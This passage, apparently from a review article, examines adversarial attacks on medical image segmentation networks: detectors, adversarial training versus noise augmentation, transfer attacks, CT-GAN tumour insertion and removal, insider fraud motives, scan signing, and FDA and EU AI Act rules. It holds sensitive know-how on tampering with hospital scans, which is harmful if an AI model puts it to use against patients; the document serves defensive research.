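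A more recent detector, described in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), disturbs a radiological image at the time of use and compares the predictions before and after. The paper reports unusually high detection rates for white-box attacks and asserts that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against the method. That is very hard to establish by experiment, since a failed attack may only mean that the attacker chose a poor loss or stopped too soon. An obvious adaptive attack would search for a perturbation that gives the same wrong answer with and without the disturbance. Halmosi and colleagues consider detectors useful in practice but not a firm defence, because an attacker can mislead several models at once.

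The noise-based defence of Lu and colleagues has a filter inside the network that removes fine diagonal detail and reweights horizontal and vertical detail. On CT images of lung nodules, their network scored 69.5% under PGD, compared with 37.6% for a plain U-Net. In a separate comparison on thyroid ultrasound, the filter helped much less than the random noise used in training. The noise raised the score under PGD by 12.6 points to 62.8%, and adding the filter raised it to 65.4%.

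Lu and colleagues also used a frequency attack, under which the network scored 71.8% on the lung nodules. But this attack mostly changes the high frequencies, where the filter is active. VAFA does most of its damage by changing coarse structure, which the filter leaves untouched.

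## Does adversarial training help with the noise and variation of ordinary scans?

Most scans that a hospital gives to a segmentation model have not been attacked, but many are noisier than the training scans or come from a different scanner. Studies that have measured the effect of these ordinary changes give only limited support for adversarial training, although Lu and colleagues describe it as the mainstream way to keep medical segmentation stable under changed conditions as well as under perturbations. A model that withstands the worst change within a budget should also withstand milder changes within it, but ordinary changes often exceed the budget.

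### Random noise and a calculated pattern of the same size

A CT scanner detects a limited number of X-ray photons along each path, and random variation in the counts appears in the image as grain, or noise. A lower dose means fewer photons and more noise. Radiologists measure noise by drawing a circle of about 1 to 3 cm² on tissue that should look uniform and taking the standard deviation of the Hounsfield unit (HU) values inside it. *Prospective evaluation of low-dose multiphase hepatic computed tomography*, a study of liver scans at three doses, measured noise in abdominal wall fat. *Low-dose abdominopelvic computed tomography in patients with lymphoma* also used muscle, liver and the inside of the aorta.

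Engineers often state noise as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the largest possible value in the image, MAX, with the standard deviation of the noise, σ:

$$PSNR = 20 \log_{10}\left(\frac{MAX}{\sigma}\right)$$

Vatian, Gusarova and colleagues, in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on the Efficiency of Interpretation*, put the usual peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of CT at 30 to 40 decibels, and that of low-dose CT at 20 to 30 or below. On the 340 HU window of the pancreas study, 40 decibels corresponds to noise of 3.4 HU, 30 decibels to 10.8 HU and 20 decibels to 34 HU. The study's perturbation limit of 10.2 HU is therefore about the size of the noise at the boundary between ordinary and low-dose scans. This conversion is rough because the same PSNR corresponds to more HU of noise on a wider window.

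Noise of this size does little harm because it mostly averages out. Suppose a network distinguishes a tumour from the surrounding pancreas by comparing the average intensity of two blocks of 5 × 5 × 5 voxels, and the true difference is 14.8 HU, the average in *PanTS*. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10.2 HU has the same root-mean-square size as an FGSM perturbation at the full budget, but it has a very different effect on the comparison:

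| Change to the scan | Difference between the blocks (HU) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.8 |
| Random noise of 10.2 HU | 14.8 ± 1.3 |
| Random noise of 34 HU | 14.8 ± 4.3 |
| Tumour raised and pancreas lowered by 10.2 HU | −5.6 |

Real CT noise is harder to average out because the reconstruction software spreads it over neighbouring voxels. If each block held only 16 independent values, the standard deviation would be 3.6 HU for an ordinary scan and 12 HU for a very low-dose one. Noise would still rarely hide the tumour in the ordinary scan, but it often could in the low-dose scan.

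In the benchmark of Malik and colleagues, Gaussian noise lowered the Dice scores of undefended networks by only 0.7 to 2.3 points on average, whereas adversarial training lowered the pancreas model's score on clean scans by almost nine. Even if adversarial training completely removed the effect of such noise, it would take away more accuracy than it restored.

### Contrast, artefacts and other hospitals

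Scans differ systematically between scanners and protocols. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports that scanner differences often affect networks across several imaging methods and body regions, and that how much depends on the imaging method. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) cites a study by Mårtensson and colleagues in which a model performed much worse on MRI scans when the scanners and protocols differed from those in training. CT should be less affected, because its intensities follow a fixed physical scale, unlike those of MRI.

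But even in CT, the timing of the contrast injection can shift a whole organ's values by more than 10.2 HU. Soft tissue without contrast lies between about 25 and 60 HU, while the pancreas averages 75.6 HU in the *PanTS* training scans, so contrast must have raised it by at least 15 HU on average. Streaks from metal implants can change the values even more. The min-max formula gives no guarantee for changes this large. Missing contrast may partly explain why the best pancreas score in *Touchstone* was six points lower in Basel than at Johns Hopkins.

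Adversarial training might still help indirectly, by teaching a network to use features that survive many kinds of change. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) cautions that features that fail under tiny adversarial perturbations do not necessarily fail under noise, blur or a change of contrast. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a network benefits from giving up these features.

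Some undefended models already handle moderate image changes well. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (Basu, 2026) tested the Segment Anything Model on the spleen in 1,051 CT slices from 41 patients. The ten test conditions included noise, blur, altered contrast and mismatched resolution, and the segmentation stayed stable when these changes were moderate. However, the spleen is easy to segment, and simulated changes may be simpler than the real differences between hospitals' scans.

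### Can scanner noise act as an adversarial example?

Vatian and colleagues asked whether ordinary noise might form a harmful pattern by chance. They trained a network, partly based on U-Net, to classify lung CT and brain MRI images. For each type, they took one image whose correct class the network gave a probability of 0.72, made 10,000 copies with different random noise, and counted how many copies brought this probability below 0.5. They repeated the experiment with three simple defences.

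| Training | CT copies misclassified | MRI copies misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | 285 |
| With a cap on signals inside the network | 60 | 68 |
| With Gaussian noise added to training images | 21 | 26 |
| With adversarial images | 12 | 15 |

The experiment shows that random noise can occasionally change a network's answer without visibly changing the image. Radiologists judged a correctly classified CT copy and a misclassified one to be visually identical. But 98% of the CT copies caused no error, and the image was already vulnerable, since a probability of 0.72 leaves little margin. The added noise was also much fainter than a scanner's. Its standard deviation was 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, which gives a PSNR of about 54 decibels. Vatian and colleagues give 30 to 40 decibels as normal.

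Adversarial training did best, but training on Gaussian noise came close. On CT, noise training prevented 179 of the 200 errors, compared with 188 for adversarial training. It also requires no attack calculations. Noise training worked here, unlike in Goodfellow and colleagues' test with FGSM, because this test used random noise. With only one image of each type, it's hard to know whether adversarial training's small advantage would hold on other images. The paper doesn't say whether the retrained networks also started at 0.72 on the test image. A network that started at 0.85 would make fewer errors simply because it had more margin.

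### Attack methods as data augmentation

Adversarial data augmentation uses an attack to make training examples harder, with the goal of improving accuracy on ordinary scans rather than stopping an attacker. *Deep Learning-based Multi-Organ CT Segmentation with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Pan, Lo and colleagues, 2023) applies this to CT with a method called AFA-MI. The method perturbs the features inside the encoder, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next, and does not change the scan itself.

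If f is the output of an encoder layer, AFA-MI first computes a perturbed version:

$$f^{adv} = S_r\left(f + \lambda + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_f \mathcal{L})\right)$$

The last term inside the brackets is FGSM applied to features instead of voxels. λ is random noise, and $S_r$ keeps the result close to the original range of values. The method then rescales the clean features to have the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the perturbed ones:

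$$f^{noisy} = \sigma^{adv}\,\frac{f - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu^{adv}$$

The rest of the network has to produce the correct outline from these rescaled features. The rescaling keeps only the attack's effect on the mean and standard deviation, so the attack's spatial pattern is lost. Training uses four limits on the range and adds up the losses.

The attack in AFA-MI may contribute very little. Pan and colleagues set ε to 0.003 but describe λ as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than 300 times as large. If the features have a standard deviation of 1, λ raises it to about 1.41 before the range limit applies, while the FGSM term can move the mean by at most 0.003. If the code matches the printed formula, AFA-MI is mostly random rescaling of features. Training with ε set to zero would show whether the gradient matters.

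Pan and colleagues tested nnU-Net with and without AFA-MI on CT scans from 60 patients, with about 12 held back for testing. They scaled intensities to between −1 and 1, then added Gaussian noise to the test scans. Each cell gives the Dice score without AFA-MI, then with it.

| Organ | Clean | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.005 | Noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.90 → 0.91 | 0.79 → 0.85 | 0.60 → 0.74 |
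| Left kidney | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.78 |
| Right kidney | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.91 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.66 → 0.75 |
| Liver | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.73 → 0.77 |
| Left lung | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.66 → 0.90 | 0.19 → 0.71 |
| Right lung | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.59 → 0.85 | 0.12 → 0.42 |
| Spinal cord | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.61 → 0.75 | 0.44 → 0.66 |
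| Stomach | 0.77 → 0.80 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.44 → 0.53 |
| Average | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.67 |

AFA-MI helped at every noise level and, unlike adversarial training on the pancreas, did not lower accuracy on clean scans. It gained only about two points on clean and slightly noisy scans, but 19 points at the highest noise level. More than half of the 19-point gain came from the lungs.

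The lung scores are puzzling. Pan and colleagues don't give the noise in HU, but if the scale from −1 to 1 covered the full 12-bit range, a standard deviation of 0.01 would be about 20 HU. That should not hide air-filled lungs, which differ from soft tissue by hundreds of HU, yet the standard network's score on the right lung fell to 0.12. Either this network was unusually fragile or the noise was stronger than described. For example, if 0.01 was the variance, the noise would be about 205 HU, far more than in a usable scan. The results at the higher noise levels are therefore hard to relate to low-dose CT.

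On the public BTCV scans, AFA-MI raised nnU-Net's average over seven organs by about one point. The gallbladder score rose most, from 0.79 to 0.82, while the stomach score fell from 0.85 to 0.84. Neither dataset included the pancreas as a target, and Pan and colleagues tested no attacks on either. They also didn't compare AFA-MI with training on ordinary Gaussian noise, which takes less computation and did nearly as well as adversarial training in the experiment by Vatian and colleagues.

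### Attacks limited to realistic changes

Patients' organs vary in shape, and scans vary in brightness, but neither variation looks like the output of FGSM. Chen, Bentley and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning*, designed an attack limited to changes of these two kinds. A generator network takes a CT slice $I_0$ and produces a smooth deformation D, which shifts each pixel slightly, and a smooth brightness field V:

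$$I_{DV} = f_D(I_0, D) + V$$

$f_D$ moves the pixels according to D. A discriminator, like those in generative adversarial networks, learns to tell the altered slices from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic changes. Another loss term pushes the segmentation away from its original result. The attacker sets the size of this shift in advance but doesn't have to choose an organ or a false outline.

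Chen and colleagues attacked a two-dimensional U-Net trained on abdominal CT and tested it on 75 patients. The table shows Dice scores as percentages for one setting of the attack.

| Slice | Pancreas | Kidneys | Liver | Spleen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.1 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Deformed only | 70.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 70.5 |
| Brightness changed only | 68.2 | 88.3 | 50.1 | 46.9 |
| Both | 53.6 | 60.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |

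The pancreas lost 26 points, while the much larger liver lost 84, so the network must have made far more labelling errors on the liver. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network is more sensitive to brightness than to shape because the training slices showed organs in many positions but without artificial shadows. The kidneys are an exception, since deformation lowered their scores more than brightness changes did.

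Some of the drop in score under deformation may not be the network's error. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they moved the expert's outline along with the organ before calculating the score. If they didn't, a perfect outline of the moved organ would still count as partly wrong. For example, a region 20 pixels wide that moves sideways by two pixels still overlaps 90% of its old position, for a Dice score of 0.90. The pancreas lost about ten points under deformation alone, so a shift of this size could explain the whole loss. The brightness results don't have this problem because changing brightness doesn't move the organs.

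Chen and colleagues left training on such images to future work. *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (Chen et al., 2020), led by a different Chen, takes up the idea for MRI. It trains on adversarial bias fields, which imitate the gradual brightening and darkening that MRI scanners produce across an image. The method places a grid of control points over the image, interpolates a smooth field between them, and multiplies the image by that field. It then adjusts the field to target the network's weaknesses and rescales it to stay within a limit.

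Chen et al. argue that many random bias fields, though simpler to use, would teach the network nothing because it already handles them. Their method extends virtual adversarial training, which penalises a network when a small perturbation changes its prediction. This penalty doesn't require an expert's outline, so the method could be useful to hospitals with many unlabelled scans. A CT version might also help against VAFA, since bias fields and VAFA both change brightness over broad areas. However, success on simulated fields would not by itself show that a model works better on an unfamiliar scanner.

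### Adversarially trained models at an unfamiliar hospital

*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) directly tested adversarial training on tissue slides from a new hospital. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise tumours in microscope images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. They compared standard training with two kinds of adversarial training, each using a budget of 2/255. One gave equal weight to clean images and images attacked with PGD. The other, TRADES, trained on clean images and added a penalty when an attack changed the network's prediction. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with accuracy under AutoAttack in the last column.

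| Training | Familiar hospitals | New hospital | New hospital, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.5 | 93.6 ± 2.5 | 0.1 |
| PGD | 95.3 | 91.4 ± 1.8 | 61.0 |
| TRADES | 93.6 | 90.5 ± 1.8 | 67.6 |

Robustness to attacks largely carried over to the new hospital, though the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack was 22 points lower there than at the familiar hospitals. Ordinary accuracy was two to three points lower than with standard training, a difference within the variation between runs.

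Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that the defended networks kept their accuracy because the differences between hospitals resemble pixel perturbations. If so, adversarial training should have reduced the drop in accuracy between hospitals, but the standard and PGD-trained networks both lost 3.9 points, and the TRADES network lost 3.1. On four collections of photographs, standard training also gave the best clean accuracy on unfamiliar types of image, in one case by more than 16 points. Alhamoud and colleagues note that earlier work found robust networks to be better starting points when developers could retrain them on the new images. A hospital with some labelled scans of its own might therefore benefit in a way that this test could not show.

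Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, found a clearer weakness in adversarial training. They trained classifiers on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound, then changed the contrast of the test images and measured the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and true answers. On X-rays, networks with adversarial training alone and networks trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images both remained sensitive to the change. Networks trained on contrast-altered images performed better. On ultrasound, adversarial training also left the classifier sensitive to contrast and lowered its accuracy on clean images.

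The comparison favours augmentation, because those networks had practised on the same kind of change that the test used. Even so, it shows that resistance to calculated perturbations doesn't automatically extend to a simple change of contrast. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches in a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(f(x+\delta), y) + \gamma\, \mathrm{JSD}\big(f(x),\, f(g(x)),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

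Here f is the network, y is the correct answer, δ is a PGD perturbation and g(x) is an augmented copy of the image. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean, augmented and attacked versions, and γ sets the weight of this penalty. On mammograms with raised contrast, only plain contrast augmentation did better than the combination. On ultrasound, the combination lost some accuracy on clean images, and two other augmentation methods handled the contrast changes better.

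The same loss would work for segmentation if it were summed over voxels. For abdominal CT, the augmented copies could imitate early, late and missing contrast, which a 10 HU budget does not cover. Researchers would still have to test the resulting model on real scans from other hospitals, and such tests are uncommon. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite a review of 516 studies of diagnostic imaging AI, fewer than 6% of which included external validation.

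### Training and testing on degraded images

Recent work on degraded medical images has used simulated artefacts instead of attacks. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 40 perturbations, including metal streaks in CT and bias fields in MRI. Each has five levels of severity, set using an index of structural similarity to the original image. The paper tests two medical versions of Segment Anything, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, and compares ways of fine-tuning them, but does not include adversarial training.

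Full fine-tuning, which retrains every parameter, gave the most robust models, with an average fall in IoU of 0.025. Low-rank adaptation, used in the medical SAM that Xia and colleagues attacked, gave the least robust, with an average fall of 0.048. Most of this gap came from SAM-Med2D. Under general perturbations, such as noise and blur, its IoU fell by 0.019 with full fine-tuning and 0.051 with low-rank adaptation, while MedSAM's fell by 0.021 and 0.025. Nine of the 15 most damaging perturbations were artefacts specific to medical imaging, so a test limited to noise and blur would miss many of the worst cases. The segmentation results cover skin, endoscopy, retinal and brain MRI images, but not CT.

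In *RobustMedSAM*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically for degraded images. They combined the encoder from MedSAM with the decoder from RobustSAM, a version of Segment Anything trained on degraded photographs, and then trained the decoder on pairs of clean and degraded medical images, with 12 kinds of degradation. This is data augmentation, not adversarial training, because they drew each degradation and its severity from a fixed list without searching for the one that harms the network most.

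With three points as the prompt, RobustMedSAM scored 0.719 on degraded images, compared with 0.613 for the original Segment Anything. Most of this improvement must come from something other than robustness, such as medical training, because the original model scored only 0.008 higher on clean images (0.621). RobustMedSAM itself scored only 0.620 on clean images, about 0.10 lower than on degraded ones, probably because its training evaluated the outlines only on degraded images. A hospital using it could therefore get less accurate outlines from clean scans than from degraded ones.

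The advantage also depends on the prompt. When the user draws a box around the target, RobustMedSAM and MedSAM score almost the same on degraded images, 0.804 and 0.801. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train MedSAM on degraded images for comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of combining two models from the effect of the training data. Their detailed results include MRI and ultrasound but no CT.

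## Could an attack reach a clinical scan, and what do regulators ask?

Noise and scanner differences affect clinical scans without anyone intending it. An adversarial perturbation requires an attacker who can alter the file before the segmentation software reads it and who knows enough about the model to calculate a harmful change. The attacker also needs a reason to prefer this to simpler fraud or sabotage.

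### From the scanner to the clinician

A technician controls the CT scanner from a workstation, which sends the finished scan to a central archive called a picture archiving and communication system (PACS). Radiologists open the scan from the archive on their own computers. Segmentation software typically copies the scan from the same archive and returns an outline, which a radiologist, radiotherapy planner or surgeon sees drawn over the scan.

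An attacker could change the scan in storage or in transit between these systems. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, tested one hospital's security with its permission and intercepted scans of a medical dummy. The hospital's network did not protect the scans with working encryption. The supplier of its archive software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that encrypting this traffic was not common practice. Hospitals may have improved since 2019. But many people also have legitimate access to scans, and the paper cites a report that attributes 56% of cyberattacks on health care to insiders.

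All the attacks in the next table require the ability to alter the scan. They differ in what else the attacker needs.

| Attack | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| White-box perturbation | The model's parameters |
| Transfer perturbation | A similar model |
| Query-based perturbation | Many runs of the target software, and its scores or outlines |
| Universal perturbation | A similar model, but not the scan in advance |
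| Adding or erasing a tumour in the image | Example scans to learn from, but no knowledge of the segmentation model |

Most experiments feed the altered image straight into the network, which makes an attack easier than it would be in a hospital. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) state this assumption explicitly in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. Clinical software may first change the voxel spacing, which blends neighbouring values and could weaken a fine-grained perturbation. An attacker who knew the processing steps could allow for them when calculating the perturbation.

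### How much does missing knowledge weaken an attack?

Bortsova and colleagues measured how transfer attacks, the kind an outsider is most likely to use, weaken as the attacker's stand-in model becomes less like the target. They attacked classifiers that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, disease in chest X-rays, and cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. They used FGSM and PGD and limited the perturbations to 1% of the intensity range, the largest size that still looked subtle in all three types of image.

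The table gives the area under the curve (AUC, where guessing scores 0.5), averaged over the two attacks and two network designs. All the networks in this test started training from random parameters.

| Attacker's stand-in model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
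| Different design, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, different data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, half as much different data | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

On the retinal photographs, an attacker with the same model design and training data as the target model lowered the AUC by 0.42. An attacker with a different design and half as much data, taken from other patients, lowered it by only 0.06. Both sets of patients came from the same collection, so an attacker using scans from another hospital might reduce the AUC by even less.

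Shared starting parameters can remove much of this protection. Many developers begin with a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. When both the target and the stand-in started this way, the attack lowered the retinal AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, meaning that the network ranked every diseased eye below every healthy one. When the two networks had different designs, the AUC still fell to 0.24. But on the lymph node images, starting from ImageNet didn't improve accuracy and made the attacks less effective.

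Bortsova and colleagues also trained target models on a tenth of the data and attacked them using models trained on other patients. The attacks barely affected targets that had started from random parameters. The result for retinal photographs is weak evidence of resistance, because the AUC was only 0.61 before the attack. The lymph node result is better evidence, since the AUC fell only from 0.81 to 0.78 or 0.79.

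These are classification results, but the transfer tests on CT segmentation also suggest that a product trained from scratch on private scans would be harder to attack than one adapted from a public model. However, VAFA transferred well even between abdominal CT networks trained from scratch.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of at-risk products avoid standard components where they can and keep details of the design and training data private. They still recommend publishing how a product was evaluated, so that others can judge its safety. Secrecy stops working if the parameters leak, and they recommend it only alongside other defences.

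### What could a wrong outline change?

In radiotherapy, planners outline the tumour and the organs near it. Software then shapes the beams to give the tumour its prescribed dose while keeping the dose to the organs below set limits. If the outline leaves out part of the tumour, that part may receive too little radiation, and the bowel may receive too much if part of it is left out.

Suppose a spherical tumour is 30 mm across and the outline lies 2 mm inside its true edge everywhere. The outline encloses only 9.2 mL of the tumour's 14.1 mL, so it misses 35%. Its Dice score is 0.79, the same as the adversarially trained pancreas model's mean score on clean scans. Planners usually add a safety margin around the tumour, which would cover some or all of such an error.

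A planner would find a 2 mm shift along a faint border much harder to notice than the scattered false patches that Li and colleagues' attack produced, because experts disagree about where such borders lie.

Even smaller errors can change whether a tumour counts as having progressed. Many cancer trials use rules called RECIST, under which a tumour has progressed if its diameter has grown by at least 20% and at least 5 mm (with several tumours, the rule applies to the sum of their diameters). A tumour that has grown from 30 to 36 mm meets both conditions. If the outline falls 1 mm short on each side, which a radiologist is unlikely to notice, the software measures 34 mm, a rise of 13%, and the patient's disease counts as stable.

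Surgeons planning to remove a pancreatic tumour need to know whether it surrounds nearby blood vessels. A segmentation that shows a false gap between the tumour and a vessel could make an operation look possible when it isn't. But surgeons also look at the scan, where they can still see the real anatomy if the perturbation misleads only the model. Volumes are harder to check by eye. Before removing part of a liver, a surgeon needs to estimate how much will remain. In a 1,500 mL liver, an outline that wrongly adds 75 mL to the remaining part raises its estimated share of the liver by five percentage points.

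The attacks that lower Dice the most are therefore the easiest for a clinician to catch. To change a treatment without being noticed, an attacker would need to make the model produce a specific, plausible outline, as Ozbulak and colleagues did on two-dimensional colour images.

### Who would have a motive?

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argue that health care is a likely place for adversarial attacks because so much money depends on algorithms' decisions. US insurers process billions of claims a year, increasingly with machine learning, and providers want higher payments than insurers want to make. Medical fraud was already a $250 billion industry, according to a figure cited in the paper, and much of it involves adjusting the system's inputs. For example, some providers routinely bill for a more expensive service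 than the one they gave.

Finlayson and colleagues describe how this might escalate. Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a classifier labels a photograph of it as malignant. A fraudulent clinic might begin by submitting photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer then checks that each photograph shows the right patient, the clinic could add an imperceptible perturbation to a genuine photograph, so that it passes the identity check and is still labeled malignant.

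Another of their examples is closer to segmentation. Regulators have shown interest in letting algorithms measure the outcome of clinical trials. A company could add perturbations to the scans taken after treatment so that its drug appears to work. In a cancer trial, the perturbations might make tumours measure slightly smaller, and the RECIST example shows that a very small change could be enough in a borderline case. The company would already hold the scans, so it wouldn't need to break into any system.

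The main objection is that anyone able to alter a scan could do harm more simply, by swapping two patients' scans, deleting a file, changing the written report or disabling the whole system. Attackers have already disabled hospital systems. In its guidance on device security, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cites the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospitals around the world, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. Dong and colleagues treat adversarial attacks as a serious threat in their survey, but they also remark that it is hard to imagine how anyone would carry them out against complex diagnostic systems. Finlayson and colleagues' own mole example supports part of the objection, since the clinic in it turns to perturbations only after an easier fraud has failed.

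The objection applies most strongly to sabotage by an outsider, who gains nothing from subtlety if a cruder attack does the same damage. It is weaker for fraud by someone with legitimate access, who needs the record to pass an audit. A swapped scan shows the wrong anatomy and a deleted one leaves a gap, while a perturbed scan still shows the right patient with the right disease. Bortsova and colleagues similarly think that in billing fraud, an altered image could be harder to detect than an altered code. But this advantage exists only where a payment or trial result depends on the software's output and no person measures the same thing. Clinicians who check every outline before radiotherapy would make such fraud much harder.

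### Adding and removing tumours

An attacker can also change what the scan shows. Mirsky and colleagues built a system, CT-GAN, that adds lung cancers to CT scans or removes them. It blanks out a small cube of the scan and uses a generative network to fill the gap with tissue that fits the surroundings. The version that adds cancers was trained on large nodules, and the version that removes them was trained on tiny benign ones.

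Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing that any had been altered. A cancer-screening model that had won a $1 million competition read the same scans. The table gives the number of readings that reported cancer.

| Scans | Radiologists | Screening model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unaltered, no cancer | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 unaltered, cancer | 29 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
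| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 9 of 90 | 4 of 30 |

The radiologists misread only one of 60 unaltered scans they were shown, so the alterations caused nearly all the other errors. Mirsky and colleagues write that the attack deceived the screening model completely, but by their own counts the model still found cancer in four patients whose tumours they had tried to remove from the scans.

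The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Most of the added cancers still passed as real (the paper gives both 60% and 70%), and about nine in ten removals succeeded. The radiologists also sometimes called real nodules fake, so a warning alone would be a poor defence.

Mirsky and colleagues also pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans without using the generative network. The one radiologist who read them recognised all ten as fake, but also judged three of ten genuine scans to be fake.

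A tumour added in this way changes a small region of the scan by a large amount and is visible to people and detectable by software, so it isn't an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense. A model that outlines the false tumour has segmented the image correctly, so neither adversarial training nor a perfectly robust model would help. The attacker also doesn't need to know anything about the model, which makes adding a tumour a better way to harm a particular patient than using a perturbation.

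Bortsova and colleagues, by contrast, argue that small perturbations are the more likely attack because they always look realistic, whereas false anatomy is hard to make realistic and may need large training sets. CT-GAN weakens this argument, at least for lung nodules, because it was trained on a public collection of 888 scans and its results deceived radiologists. But a nodule is small and often surrounded by air. It may be much harder to reshape a pancreas so that it still fits the vessels and bowel around it.

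### Protecting the file instead of the model

Both kinds of attack change the file after the scanner has produced it, so a hospital could check whether the file has changed. Finlayson and colleagues suggest computing a hash, a short code derived from the data, when the scan is captured. If the segmentation software later computes the same hash from its copy, the scan is almost certainly unaltered. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the scanner add a digital signature, which also shows where the scan came from. The DICOM format already supports signatures, but Mirsky's group had not seen any archive use them.

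This protection doesn't depend on a perturbation budget or reduce accuracy on clean scans. It would detect a change of 1 HU as readily as a false tumour. But the software has to check the code before any legitimate processing changes the voxels, and the hospital has to store the codes or signing keys securely. It also doesn't protect older unsigned scans, or stop an attacker who controls the scanner or the segmentation software. Adversarial training would still be useful in those cases, and as a backup if the signing system failed.

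Watermarks can also reveal tampering, but they hide information in the image itself and can therefore mislead a model. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, added watermarks to X-ray, MRI and CT images and tested three classifiers. On CT, accuracy fell by almost 50% with the strongest watermarks, and one network lost 12.2% with the faintest. These figures are for the most damaging position at each strength, so a watermark placed elsewhere might do less harm. A signature avoids the problem because it is stored in the file alongside the image and doesn't change the voxels.

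### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, covers any medical device that contains software, whether or not it connects to a network. The agency recommends that manufacturers analyse threats, test the device's security and include the results when they apply to sell it. Its recommended controls include protecting data integrity. The guidance is not binding.

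Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets the binding requirements. Makers of "cyber devices", broadly devices with software that can connect to the internet, must plan for newly discovered weaknesses, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list the device's software components. The section doesn't mention adversarial examples.

FDA covers AI more directly in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Applications for cyber devices would have to address several AI-specific risks, including model evasion, according to a law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. Another firm's summary, Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, describes model evasion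 as crafting inputs to deceive a model, which is an adversarial attack. FDA marked the draft "Not for implementation" and has placed the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, below the A-list of priorities.

Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* points manufacturers to industry guidance, AAMI CR515:2025, on analysing threats to medical devices that use machine learning.

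A manufacturer could address the risk of model evasion by making the model robust, signing scans, restricting access or requiring a clinician to approve every outline. The summaries of the draft guidance describe risks to address but do not mention a required training method. Even the final version could not make adversarial training compulsory, because it would still be guidance.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

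European law is more explicit about adversarial attacks. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This must include, "where appropriate", technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use adversarial examples. Software that outlines organs for diagnosis or treatment will usually count as high-risk, because that category includes medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale.

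The article sets no perturbation budget, test attack or minimum score, and it doesn't mention adversarial training. The words "where appropriate" allow manufacturers to argue that another measure fits their product better. A company whose model loses nine Dice points on clean scans after adversarial training might reasonably argue that the defence conflicts with the article's accuracy requirement.

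These duties do not yet apply. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a law amending the Act, moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act includes medical devices in this group, so the later date probably applies to segmentation software.

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2019 against keeping vulnerable algorithms out of use until they are robust. They thought the delay could do more harm than good, since the algorithms might help millions of patients and adequate defences were not close. They also warned that rules written too early might target the wrong threats. They preferred gradual steps such as storing hashes, which would fit both the FDA's recommendations on data integrity and Article 15's requirement for detection.

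### Evidence from products in use

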